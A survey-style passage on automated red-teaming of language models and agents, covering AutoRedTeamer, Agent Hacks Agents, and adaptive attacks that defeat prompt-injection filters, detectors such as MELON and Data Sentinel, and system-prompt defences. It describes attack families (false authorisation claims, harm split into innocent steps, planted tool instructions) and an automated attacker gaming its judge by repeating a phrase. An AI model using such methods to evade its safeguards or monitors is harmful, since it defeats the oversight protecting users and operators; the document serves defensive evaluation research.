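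NeuronFuzz, Xu and colleagues' own tool, guides its search with a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate how strongly the model has registered a prompt as harmful. The fuzzer favours prompts with lower scores. It can therefore rank two prompts that would both be refused, much as AFL distinguishes between two files that do not crash. On GPT-OSS-20B, NeuronFuzz succeeded on 96% of requests, twice as many as LLM-Fuzzer. If a run had no success, testers could still report how far the score fell, but that would give no information about prompts the fuzzer never tried.

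A company that rents its model cannot use any of these three methods, because they all need access to the model's internals. For the help-desk assistant, the company could instead sort the fuzzer's prompts by forbidden goal and technique, and make a table of how often the fuzzer tried each combination. The table would show, for example, that the fuzzer had never tried to obtain a colleague's ticket through a planted document, but only if the tester had thought to include that combination.

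## AutoRedTeamer and Agent Hacks Agents: tools that learn new attacks

A prompt fuzzer can only build on the templates and mutation operators that its developers supply. The developers of some newer tools claim that they also adapt to new attacks, which can mean three things:

- Revision: the tool changes its next message in response to the target's last reply, as PyRIT and GPTFuzzer do. It may keep nothing when the session ends.
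- Memory: the tool records which attacks worked and uses the record on later tasks or targets.
- Intake: the tool reads about an attack that somebody else has published and turns the description into code it can run.

Suppose a researcher publishes a new jailbreak. The next day, a tool that only revises its messages could find it only by luck, and a tool with a memory has no record of it until the jailbreak has worked once. A tool with intake can read the paper and try the jailbreak on the help-desk assistant.

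### Revision, memory and intake in practice

It is hard to capture in a fixed benchmark how an attacker revises an attack. *AJAR* (2026) notes that public test suites standardise goals and labels but do not model a loop in which each message depends on the last reply. Recent attacks plan several turns ahead or escalate gradually, so a tester must track failed conversations and abandoned branches as well as prompts and scores.

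*RedCodeAgent* (2025) is a simple example of a tool with memory. It attacks agents that write and run code, and stores each successful attack. Before a new test case, it retrieves the three most similar stored attacks. If a tool like this had once got the help-desk assistant to write a birthday poem, it would look up that attack when the next goal was a limerick.

Tools also differ in what they change to improve their attacks. *AutoRISE* (2026) distinguishes tools that refine individual prompts from tools such as AutoDAN-Turbo, which build a library of strategies described in ordinary language. Neither kind changes the program that turns a strategy into a prompt. AutoRISE has a coding agent rewrite that program too. GPT-Red's developers trained the attacker model itself.

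When a tool adds an attack from a paper, the main question is whether the code matches the published attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 papers on jailbreaks into working code. One agent planned the program, another wrote it, and a third checked it line by line against the plan. This took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack. For eight of the attacks, the agents had only the paper's text to work from.

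The team then ran each attack under the conditions in its original paper. The success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but positive and negative differences cancel out in that figure. The average size of the gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. The procedure also favours high results, because only attacks that fall more than ten points short get a second round of repairs.

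A tool can be called an agent without having memory or a way to take in new attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes systems in which the operator states a goal in plain language. The agent picks attack strategies, alters the prompts, runs them and has a language model score the replies. The operator doesn't have to set up each part by hand, but the agent can do all of this with strategies it already had.

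### How AutoRedTeamer turns papers into attacks

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, combined revision, memory and intake in one tool, first released in March 2025. One agent builds a library of attacks, and another uses the library to test a target. The library starts with four attacks devised by people, and the first agent extends it as follows:

1. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for work on jailbreaks from the past year and retrieves the abstracts.
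2. It scores each paper on how novel the method is, how much it differs from the attacks already in the library, and how well it reportedly works. It drops papers below a set score.
3. It drafts proposals from the remaining papers. Some implement a published attack directly, while others combine ideas from several papers. None may require access to the model's internals.
4. It writes each proposal as a Python class with the same interface as the other attacks, so that the testing agent can use any of them in the same way.
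5. It runs the new attack on a sample from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If fewer than 30% succeed, it revises the code. The attack joins the library only if it passes this threshold.

The threshold keeps out code that does not work, but it is a rough filter. Zhou and colleagues report that the whole intake stage took 82 model calls and, according to the main text, produced eight attacks (the appendix lists 13). Eight attacks would mean about ten calls each, so if the total includes the test runs, each attack was tested on only a handful of requests. With ten requests, an attack that works 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of reaching the 30% threshold.

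A fixed threshold also suits weak targets better than strong ones. The best single template in the study succeeded on only 14% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it would have failed a test against that model. And a threshold for single attacks can exclude those that are useful only in combination. Zhou and colleagues found that many of the combinations their tool reused included attacks with low individual success rates.

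### How AutoRedTeamer uses its memory

The testing agent can apply several attacks in a row to the same request. Its memory has three parts: earlier requests and the attacks chosen for them, running statistics for each attack (success rate, number of model calls and number of uses), and the sequence already tried on the current request. It also records how well combinations of attacks have worked.

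For each new request, AutoRedTeamer's agent looks up similar earlier ones, and a language model chooses the next attack by following written instructions. GPTFuzzer instead uses a formula to divide its attempts between successful and untried seeds. AutoRedTeamer's instructions tell the model to prefer attacks with fewer than ten attempts, to favour those that cost nothing, and to avoid repeating failures without a good reason. Suppose attack A has worked on 8 of 20 requests to the help-desk assistant, attack B has worked on 1 of 3, and attack C has not been tried. The instructions favour B and C over A until the tool has more evidence about them.

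Zhou and colleagues tested the memory on GPT-4o. The complete tool succeeded on 69% of requests, compared with 43% without the record of earlier successes and 12% when attacks were chosen at random. The version without memory also needed 24 calls per request instead of 16.

The memory also stores the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly reports one success in five tries, the memory records a 20% success rate for an attack that never works, and the tool may waste further attempts on it. The record can also go out of date when a provider changes the model.

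### The HarmBench results of 2025

The main experiment used 240 HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the attack success rates. In PAIR and TAP, an attacker model revises its prompts, and TAP explores several branches at once. Rainbow Teaming builds a varied collection of prompts. The Pliny prompt is a single human-written jailbreak from AutoRedTeamer's starting library.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
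|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% |
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% | 16% | 71% | 0% |
| Pliny prompt | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% |

AutoDAN-Turbo had a higher success rate than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o and the same rate on Mixtral, although according to the paper's caption AutoRedTeamer had a higher success rate at a lower cost on all four models. In the abstract, published at NeurIPS 2025, Zhou and colleagues claim 20% higher success only for Llama 3.1 70B. AutoRedTeamer's 82% on that model is about a fifth more than AutoDAN-Turbo's 67%.

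Whether AutoRedTeamer needs fewer model calls than AutoDAN-Turbo depends on how many requests a tester has. On Llama, AutoRedTeamer used 14 calls per request and AutoDAN-Turbo used eight, but AutoDAN-Turbo had already used 60,000 calls to build its library, compared with AutoRedTeamer's 82. AutoDAN-Turbo would use fewer calls in total only after about 10,000 requests.

All four targets are long out of date, so the absolute figures matter less now than what each part of the tool contributed. On Llama, the success rate was 75% with only the four starting attacks, 78% with only the attacks from the intake stage, and 82% with the full library. Adding the intake attacks to the starting four therefore raised the success rate by seven points, or about 17 of the 240 requests.

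Zhou and colleagues also took the most successful combinations from the tool's memory and ran each one on HarmBench by itself. The best, with an 83% success rate, joined the Pliny prompt to ArtPrompt, which disguises individual words. The team picked this combination after seeing the results, which slightly inflates its score, but the pair matched the complete tool using only attacks from the starting library.

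In another experiment, AutoRedTeamer started from the names of 314 risk categories and wrote its own test requests. Its success rate on the 8B version of Llama 3 was 90%, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench, a set of requests curated by people for the same categories. AutoRedTeamer could refine its requests after each failure, while AIR-Bench's stayed fixed, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of revision.

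### Agent Hacks Agents: a hypothesis before each attack

When a stored attack stops working after an update, the tester cannot tell whether the weakness is gone or just can't be triggered with the old wording. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve this by storing explanations of why attacks work, which it calls vulnerability concepts. The paper's tool, AHA, attacks agents that can edit files and run commands.

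One of their concepts concerns agents that accept a claim of ownership without checking it. Applied to the help-desk assistant, its five parts would be:

- Mechanism: the assistant treats an employee's claim to own a ticket as proof.
- Enabling condition: nothing outside the model checks who owns the ticket.
- Attack example: a request that includes such a claim.
- Harmful outcome: the assistant displays a colleague's ticket.
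- Falsifier: the assistant looks up the owner before it answers.

The falsifier is the observation that would refute the explanation. If the attack fails after an update and the log shows the assistant looking up the owner, the company has evidence that it has removed the weakness. If the attack fails without that check, the weakness may remain, and the attack may need different wording to succeed.

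AHA finds concepts in a loop of up to 100 rounds, in which several AI agents have separate jobs:

1. The Researcher chooses a task and a purpose for the round. The round may look for a new mechanism, explore one that has already worked, try an accepted concept on a different kind of task, or retest a doubtful one.
2. The Hypothesizer writes down the mechanism, the failure it predicts and the falsifier.
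3. The Attack-Designer writes an attack to test that hypothesis, which it may not change.
4. The program runs the attack in a fresh, isolated copy of the target, and a judge decides whether it did harm.
5. The Reflector compares the log with the hypothesis and marks it as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive.
6. The Researcher updates the record of concepts and the links between them.

After every ten rounds, a Critic with no memory of the earlier work looks for vague hypotheses, neglected kinds of harm and attacks that merely exploit the judge.

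Fixing the hypothesis first prevents AHA from inventing an explanation after an attack succeeds. Suppose the assistant reveals the ticket because the search program retrieved it as an ordinary document. The judge would count a success, but the result would not confirm the hypothesis about ownership claims, because the ownership claim did not cause the leak. This safeguard depends on the Reflector reading the log correctly, and the Reflector may make the same mistakes as the Hypothesizer because both run on the same model.

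### When AHA accepts a concept

AHA accepts a concept when three conditions hold. It needs at least three confirmations, at least one of them from an attack that the judge counted as successful, and a confidence of 0.6 or more, where confidence is

(confirmed + 1) / (observed + 2).

Only conclusive tests count as observations. The added numbers act like one imaginary confirmation and one imaginary refutation, which pull the result towards one half when there is little evidence. For example:

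- With 3 confirmations in 4 observations, the confidence is 4/6, or about 0.67, and the concept passes.
- With 3 confirmations in 6 observations, it is 4/8, or 0.5, and the concept fails.

A single confirmation in a single test also gives 0.67, so the minimum of three is needed to exclude lucky first attempts. The rule is still lenient, because a concept whose prediction holds only half the time has a 31% chance of being confirmed at least three times in four independent tests, which is enough to pass.

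To test whether repeated confirmation helps, Mao and colleagues let AHA accept concepts after one success. The average success rate on new tasks fell from 47.0% to 43.0%. Removing the falsifier and the check on the mechanism lowered it much more, to 33.6%.

Without the Critic, the success rate was 41.2%. In one setting, removing the Critic barely changed AHA's success rate during the search (from 74.0% to 72.5%) but lowered its success rate on new tasks by 17.8 points. Success during a search can therefore be a poor predictor of success on new tasks.

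### The test on Claude Code and Codex

Mao and colleagues tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran each agent on three models from other companies: MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The results therefore apply to the agent software combined with those models, and do not show how Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models would behave as targets. The agents also ran without asking for human approval, which removed a guardrail that could have stopped some attacks.

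The attacks came from three benchmarks. In AgentHazard, the attacker is the user and sends several messages. In AgentDyn, the attacker plants instructions in the results of the agent's tools, and DTap includes both kinds of attack. The two agents, three models and three benchmarks gave 18 settings, and AHA searched each one separately.

The searches produced 117 accepted concepts in eight families. The two largest families are false claims of authorisation (29 concepts) and harm split into steps that each look innocent (23). The 117 include repeats, because AHA could find the same weakness in several settings. False claims of authorisation appeared in 15 of the 18 settings.

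The accepted concepts have a total of 574 confirmations and 85 refutations. AHA also recorded 269 failed ideas so that later rounds would not repeat them. Mao and colleagues observe that text that merely claimed a permission tended to fail, while attacks were more likely to work if they gave the agent something to resolve before it could finish its task.

For the final test, the team froze the concepts and used tasks that AHA had not seen: 90 from AgentHazard, 56 from AgentDyn and 98 from DTap. A language model chose one concept for each task and wrote a single attack, without feedback or a second try.

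The team tested five other methods in the same way, using what each had saved from its own search: an attack program (AutoRISE), a library of strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo), an archive of attacks (T-MAP), a set of starting texts (IterInject), and recipes for rewriting requests (ReNeLLM). The "public attacks" in the table are ones the benchmarks' developers had published. The averages weight all 18 settings equally.

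| Method | AgentHazard | AgentDyn | DTap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 76.1% | 22.6% | 42.2% | 47.0% |
| Public attacks | 60.0% | 8.0% | 42.9% | 37.0% |
| AutoRISE | 54.1% | 6.3% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| IterInject | 57.8% | 5.4% | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| T-MAP | 60.2% | 3.3% | 32.1% | 31.9% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 50.2% | 5.7% | 34.7% | 30.2% |
| ReNeLLM | 45.4% | 0.6% | 26.7% | 24.2% |

Mao and colleagues compare AHA's 47.0% with the 32.8% of AutoRISE, the best of the other learned methods. But the public attacks, which needed no search, averaged 37.0%, higher than every learned method except AHA. On DTap, they slightly outperformed AHA too.

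The comparison favours the public attacks because the AgentHazard and DTap benchmarks supply an attack for each task, including those in the final test. AHA and the other methods did not have access to these attacks and had to apply a general idea to an unfamiliar task. A company testing its own help-desk assistant is in the same position, because nobody has published attacks written for its tasks. If a public benchmark already covers an agent, replaying the published attacks is a sensible first step.

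### How far to trust AHA's lead

The AgentHazard results are the least certain because their judge is a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. According to AHA's own instructions, this judge sometimes counts a run as harmful when the target refused. The Reflector can overrule the judge during the search, but the final success rates use the judge's verdict alone. AgentDyn and DTap instead check whether the harmful action took place, for example by looking for deleted records. AHA clearly outperforms the public attacks on AgentDyn and matches them on DTap.

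AHA's lead over most of the other methods is partly due to a stronger attacker model. AHA used Claude Opus 4.8 to attack Claude Code and GPT-5.5 to attack Codex, while the four other methods besides AutoRISE used Qwen 3.7 Max. Mao and colleagues therefore repeated the test with AHA using Qwen against Claude Code running on DeepSeek. AHA's lead over the best of those four methods on each benchmark averaged 12 points with Opus and 4 with Qwen, and AHA lost its lead on AgentHazard when it used Qwen.

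AutoRISE and AHA ran on the same models, so the choice of model can't explain the 14-point gap between their scores. AHA's falsifier is a likely cause, since AHA scored 33.6% without it, close to AutoRISE's 32.8%.

The test also suits AHA because it allows only one attack, without feedback. This measures how well stored knowledge transfers to a new task, which is the purpose of AHA's concepts. AutoDAN-Turbo normally makes many attempts at each request, so its low score does not show how well it would do with repeated attempts.

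AHA made 1,228 attack attempts during its searches across all 18 settings, fewer than any other method. But this count leaves out the separate model calls that each attempt needs for the hypothesis, the attack and the analysis, so it is a poor guide to what the searches cost.

Mao and colleagues found that concepts kept much of their effectiveness when moved to another model or agent. On AgentHazard, concepts moved from one model to another were on average 88% as successful as those found directly on the second model. Moving concepts between Claude Code and Codex lowered their success rate by six to nine points. But concepts from DTap succeeded on only 7.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, so a memory built on one kind of work may be of little use on another.

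### Turning concepts into repairs

Each concept describes the condition that makes an attack possible, so it also suggests a fix. Mao and colleagues designed one patch for each of the seven families that AHA used in its final attacks on AgentHazard. The patch for false claims of authorisation requires authorisation from the operator before any privileged change. The patch for harm split into steps compares the combined effect of the agent's actions with what the task permits.

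Both checks run outside the model, much like the access check that would fix the help-desk assistant's ticket fault. The operator has to supply the rules they enforce.

With all the patches in place, AHA's success rate on AgentHazard fell from 76.1% to 35.0%. The best general defence, a language model that screened incoming messages, reduced it to 49.4%. More than three-quarters of the attacks in this test came from two families (split harm, and harmful requests with an innocent stated purpose), so there is much less evidence for the other patches. For example, only 18 of the 540 attacks relied on claims of authorisation.

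Mao and colleagues tested the patches by replaying the same attacks, so AHA had no chance to look for a way around the patches. The patches stopped many known attacks, but this static test doesn't show how well they would work against an attacker who knew about them. A company would also need to measure how much legitimate work the patches block.

### New kinds of attack and new combinations

For both tools, a "new" attack is one that is new to the tool, not necessarily to the research community. AutoRedTeamer scores a paper partly by how much its attack differs from those in the library. When AHA looks for a new mechanism, it looks for one missing from its own record.

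Zhou and colleagues describe only two of the attacks that AutoRedTeamer added as novel, one based on cultural references and one on puzzles. The cultural attack succeeded on 48% of requests to Llama 3.1 70B, a respectable rate for a single attack. But it relies partly on changing the language, and the puzzle attack hides the request by encoding it, which clearly resembles ArtPrompt. Both could count as new kinds of attack or as variations on old ones, depending on how broadly one defines a kind.

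AHA's eight families include requests presented as fiction, false signs of trust and claims of authority, all familiar from jailbreaks or fraud. The test also encouraged some of these families. AgentHazard requires the attacker to send three to seven messages, so attacks that spread harm over several steps are a natural result. For planted instructions, AHA and the other methods also received examples from a public competition.

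Mao and colleagues had a model write attacks that each combined two linked concepts, with each concept supporting the other. These attacks succeeded more often than single-concept attacks on AgentHazard (by 4.4 points) and DTap (by 6.1 points), but less often on AgentDyn (by 7.1 points). In AutoRedTeamer's tests, combinations were generally more successful than single attacks.

A variant of known attacks can still be dangerous, as EchoLeak was. A company that uses a tool like AHA on its help-desk assistant may learn which known weaknesses the assistant has, even if the tool produces no new kind of attack.

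A test of whether these tools invent new attacks would have to rule out recall, because the models that write the attacks may have been trained on descriptions of them. One way would be to use a model whose training data ended before researchers first described some kind of attack, withhold later papers from it, and see whether the tool finds that attack by itself. AutoRedTeamer's intake stage would have to be switched off for this, because it is designed to find attacks that other people have already discovered.

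## Twelve defences tested by attackers that adapt

Mao and colleagues tested their patches by replaying attacks written before the patches existed. Researchers often test a new defence in a similar way, using a stored set of attacks or a general attack algorithm that isn't tailored to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of twelve recent defences. Most of the twelve had held attackers to near-zero success rates in their developers' own tests. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

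Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. They see the result as a repeat of an old mistake. For years, researchers published defences meant to protect image classifiers from small changes to images designed to fool them, and others regularly broke these defences with variants of simple, known attacks.

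### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks repeat four steps:

1. Propose: write one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score: try them on the defended target and measure how close each came to success.
3. Select: keep the most promising ones.
4. Update: use the results to change how the next candidates are written.

GPTFuzzer's search also fits this description. Nasr and colleagues argue that existing ideas are enough if an attacker adapts them carefully to the defence, and they do not claim to have invented a new attack. They used the loop in four forms.

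The gradient-based attack uses the model's internals to calculate which changes to a text would make the forbidden reply more likely. Small changes in wording affect a language model unpredictably, so the team considers this method unreliable and used it against only one defence.

In the reinforcement-learning form, an attacker model without safety training first receives the defence's description from its developers' paper. It then writes an attack, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions on a test case, training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that scored well.

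The search-based form leaves the attacker model unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, and the program keeps a collection of good attempts that differ in length and content. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no result would not separate near misses from hopeless attempts. GPTFuzzer had this problem when every template scored zero. The search stops if it has not succeeded after 800 queries.

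The last form is a contest in which people write the attacks.

An automatic attacker can also learn to exploit the score. An attack on StruQ, one of the defences, counted as successful if the model printed a certain phrase. Models tend to echo a phrase that is repeated many times, so the attacker scored highly by repeating it, which revealed nothing about the defence. The team therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

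### Results for the four families of defence

Nasr and colleagues ran eight of the defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark the AgentVigil team also used. The table compares one fixed attack supplied with the benchmark to the search-based attack. It also gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
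|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a static test on that model would have given every defence a perfect score.

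**Prompt-based defences** add instructions for the model. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report success rates "as low as 1%" for the fixed attack and above 95% for the search. The 1% appears to come from Spotlighting on a model trained to resist injections, where the search reached 99%. On Gemini, the fixed attack succeeded much more often to begin with, and neither defence had much effect on either attack. Repeating the user's instructions had worked much better against AgentVigil, though on a different model. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a step needed to finish the user's task, so reminding the model of the user's task did not help.

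The paper concludes that these two defences add no robustness. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. But the search ran only once on each case, and its results vary considerably between runs. Adding the Protect AI filter to the same model appeared to raise the success rate by six points, which suggests how much chance can affect the results.

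The third prompt-based defence, RPO, adds a computed string of text intended to block jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient-based attack 96%.

**Trained defences** fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, had a success rate of 2% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, according to its developers, but the search reached 96%. Compared with the model without this training, MetaSecAlign raised the median number of queries the search needed from 14 to 37, but lowered its success rate only from 100% to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers, which is designed to stop jailbreaks.

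**Filters** are separate programs that try to recognise an attack before the model acts on it. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial Google product whose design is not public. The search used to attack these filters received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which showed when a rewording had made a text look less suspicious. It succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard and in 90% to 94% against the other three.

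Two of the filters barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack. PromptGuard lowered it from 30% to 26%, and Model Armor lowered it to 28%. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. Nasr and colleagues treat such losses as a sign of false alarms, and doubt that a filter would keep its modest advantage once adjusted to an acceptable rate of false alarms. They write that all the filters substantially reduced the agents' usefulness, but PromptGuard reduced Gemini's by only two points.

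**Secret-knowledge defences** use a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. Data Sentinel gives a second model the suspect text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the second model does not repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it. A successful attack must therefore let the second model repeat the key but still redirect the main model to another task. The attacker's scores stayed low for a long time, so a test that stopped early would have made the defence look sound. Midway through training, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked, refined them quickly, and eventually bypassed the check in every case.

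### MELON and the value of a secret

MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call cannot have come from the user's request, so MELON attributes it to something in the tools' results.

Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON, run on Llama 3.3 70B, separate the effect of adapting from the effect of knowing the defence. The fixed attack succeeded in 23% of cases. An adaptive search with no information about MELON reached 76%, because some of its texts happened to trigger the harmful call only in the normal run. When the attacker model received MELON's paper and implementation, it soon wrote texts that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

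Adaptation therefore accounts for 53 points of the increase and knowledge of the defence for another 19. Keeping MELON secret would have protected about one case in five, and only until somebody published or guessed how it worked. A company that relies on an unpublished filter for its help-desk assistant can take only a little comfort from this. The comparison covers a single model, and luck may have affected either search.

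### The contest between people and the search program

More than 500 people took part in the human contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to read and watched its reasoning and tool calls as it worked. Nobody told them which defence, if any, was in place. Shorter successful texts earned more points.

The contest and the automatic search had 29 scenarios in common. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. These figures compare one run of a program with the combined efforts of several hundred people, so they do not show that a typical person is better than the search. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

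Most submissions failed. On GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded. But so many people tried repeatedly that this rate was enough to break the defence.

The success rate per submission is a poor measure of how well a defence works. Submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models, for instance 24% compared with 9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, so the difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and how often they submitted shorter versions of a text that had already worked.

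The contest gives security teams a reason not to rely on an automatic attacker alone. Nasr and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand, because its designer often knows best where it is weak. They also want human testers to receive full details of the defence, which the contest's participants did not have.

### Adaptive tests from 2026

Later teams have repeated the comparison with other attacks and models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven defences on AgentDojo with six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The true gap may be smaller, because the team ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing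 time, ran the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable.

He and colleagues also explain why such different defences fail in similar ways. All of them check whether a piece of text looks or behaves like an injection, and the attacker controls that text. An attacker can keep the same goal and change whatever feature the defence inspects. However, rewording the injection does not change the user's request.

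Their own defence, RETA, trains the agent to reason at each step about whether its next action follows from the user's request. If an employee asks the help-desk assistant how to clear a paper jam and a supplier's manual contains an instruction to look up tickets, the lookup does not follow from the request. An attacker model supplies the training examples. It gets an extra reward for strategies that earlier examples do not cover, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one strategy.

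RETA kept the success rates of all six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on two models. Its developers ran these tests themselves, as the developers of the twelve earlier defences had done, but they did use adaptive attacks. The attacks used for training were developed against a frozen, undefended model. Nasr and colleagues note that for image classifiers, only training that kept generating new attacks on the improving model produced meaningful robustness. An attacker built by another team specifically to defeat RETA would be a better test.

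*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents that use websites. The agent visits a page on which the attacker has placed an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a notice that the session has expired. The pop-up's button leads to a page the attacker controls, but that address appears only in the page's code, not in the screenshot. An attack counts as successful if logs of the agent's actions and of the websites show that the agent typed into a false login form, granted a permission or downloaded a file.

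The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise a page for up to ten rounds. Its success rate averaged 92% across ten defences for agents that see only screenshots, and 92% across eleven defences for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

For most of these defences, however, adaptation made little difference. All but a few already failed at least 87% of the time against the team's new fixed pop-ups, roughly as often as an agent with no defence. Several of the same defences had stopped nearly all attacks from an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly stated the harmful request. Adaptation had the clearest effect on SnapGuard, which checks a screenshot's visual complexity and looks for certain phrases. Against agents with the list of page elements, the attacks' success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6%.

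Zhang and colleagues also measured false alarms. DeAction, which compares each proposed action with the user's task, was among the more resistant defences, but it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs for agents with the list of page elements. They then retrained another detector, WARD, on their own attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every fixed attack, but it also flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups for agents with the list and 39% for the others, up from about 1%, apparently because it had learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks.

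### Whether such a strong attacker is realistic

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence works, not what resources an attacker needs to break it. They therefore allowed attackers advantages that few criminals have, such as unlimited queries, access to a filter's confidence scores and a rented cluster of processors. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power, so that the result does not depend on the tester's budget. A defence may legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defence secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours.

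Where the search-based attack succeeded, it needed a median of only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Reinforcement learning needed more, with at least 160 messages for each test case. It also relied on scores that measure the probability the model assigns to the desired reply, and not every provider reveals those probabilities.

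Access is a more serious limit than cost. An outsider who emails an employee does not normally see Copilot's answer or the score from Microsoft's classifier, and a help desk may lock an account after a few blocked messages. But an attacker can practise on a different system. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked against one agent and tried them unchanged on agents running two other models, protected by the same defences. Average success rates were between 84% and 95%. A company that builds its assistant from a popular model and a free filter should assume that attackers can set up a copy.

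A model's own resistance to prompt injection can still delay a successful attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent under adaptive attack. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The much lower observed rate at a hundred suggests that some cases are far more resistant than others.

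Another objection is that filters stop unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what a company receives. Nasr and colleagues agree, calling filters a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence because they are easy to install and block some opportunistic attacks. Their results support this for PIGuard, which stopped the fixed attack on Gemini every time. The case for installing PromptGuard or Model Armor is weaker, because both let through most of the attempts that would have succeeded in the same attack.

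### An output filter with no recorded leaks

One defence seems to have survived a long adaptive attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, into a system prompt and had an attacker model try to extract them. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. Both the attacker and the target ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, basing each new round on the best earlier messages and the replies it had received.

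The team tried several common defences separately and ran each until the attacker had extracted nearly everything:

| Defence | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |

None of them had failed this badly after 25 rounds. Each defence leaked little or nothing for a long time, then leaked the secrets in a single round. Deep and colleagues conclude that a test of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds is likely to overestimate a defence.

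The exception was an output filter, a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. It had no recorded leaks, either alone or combined with the other defences. The paper reports 15,000 attacks in total, although the six runs of 5,000 that it describes would make 30,000.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the judge worked in almost the same way as the filter. It counted a leak when the reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of the system prompt. The filter had already blocked replies like these, so the judge had almost nothing left to find. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it into a simple code, both programs would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They showed that persuasion has no effect on a text comparison, which is useful, but they did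 not show that no secret got out.

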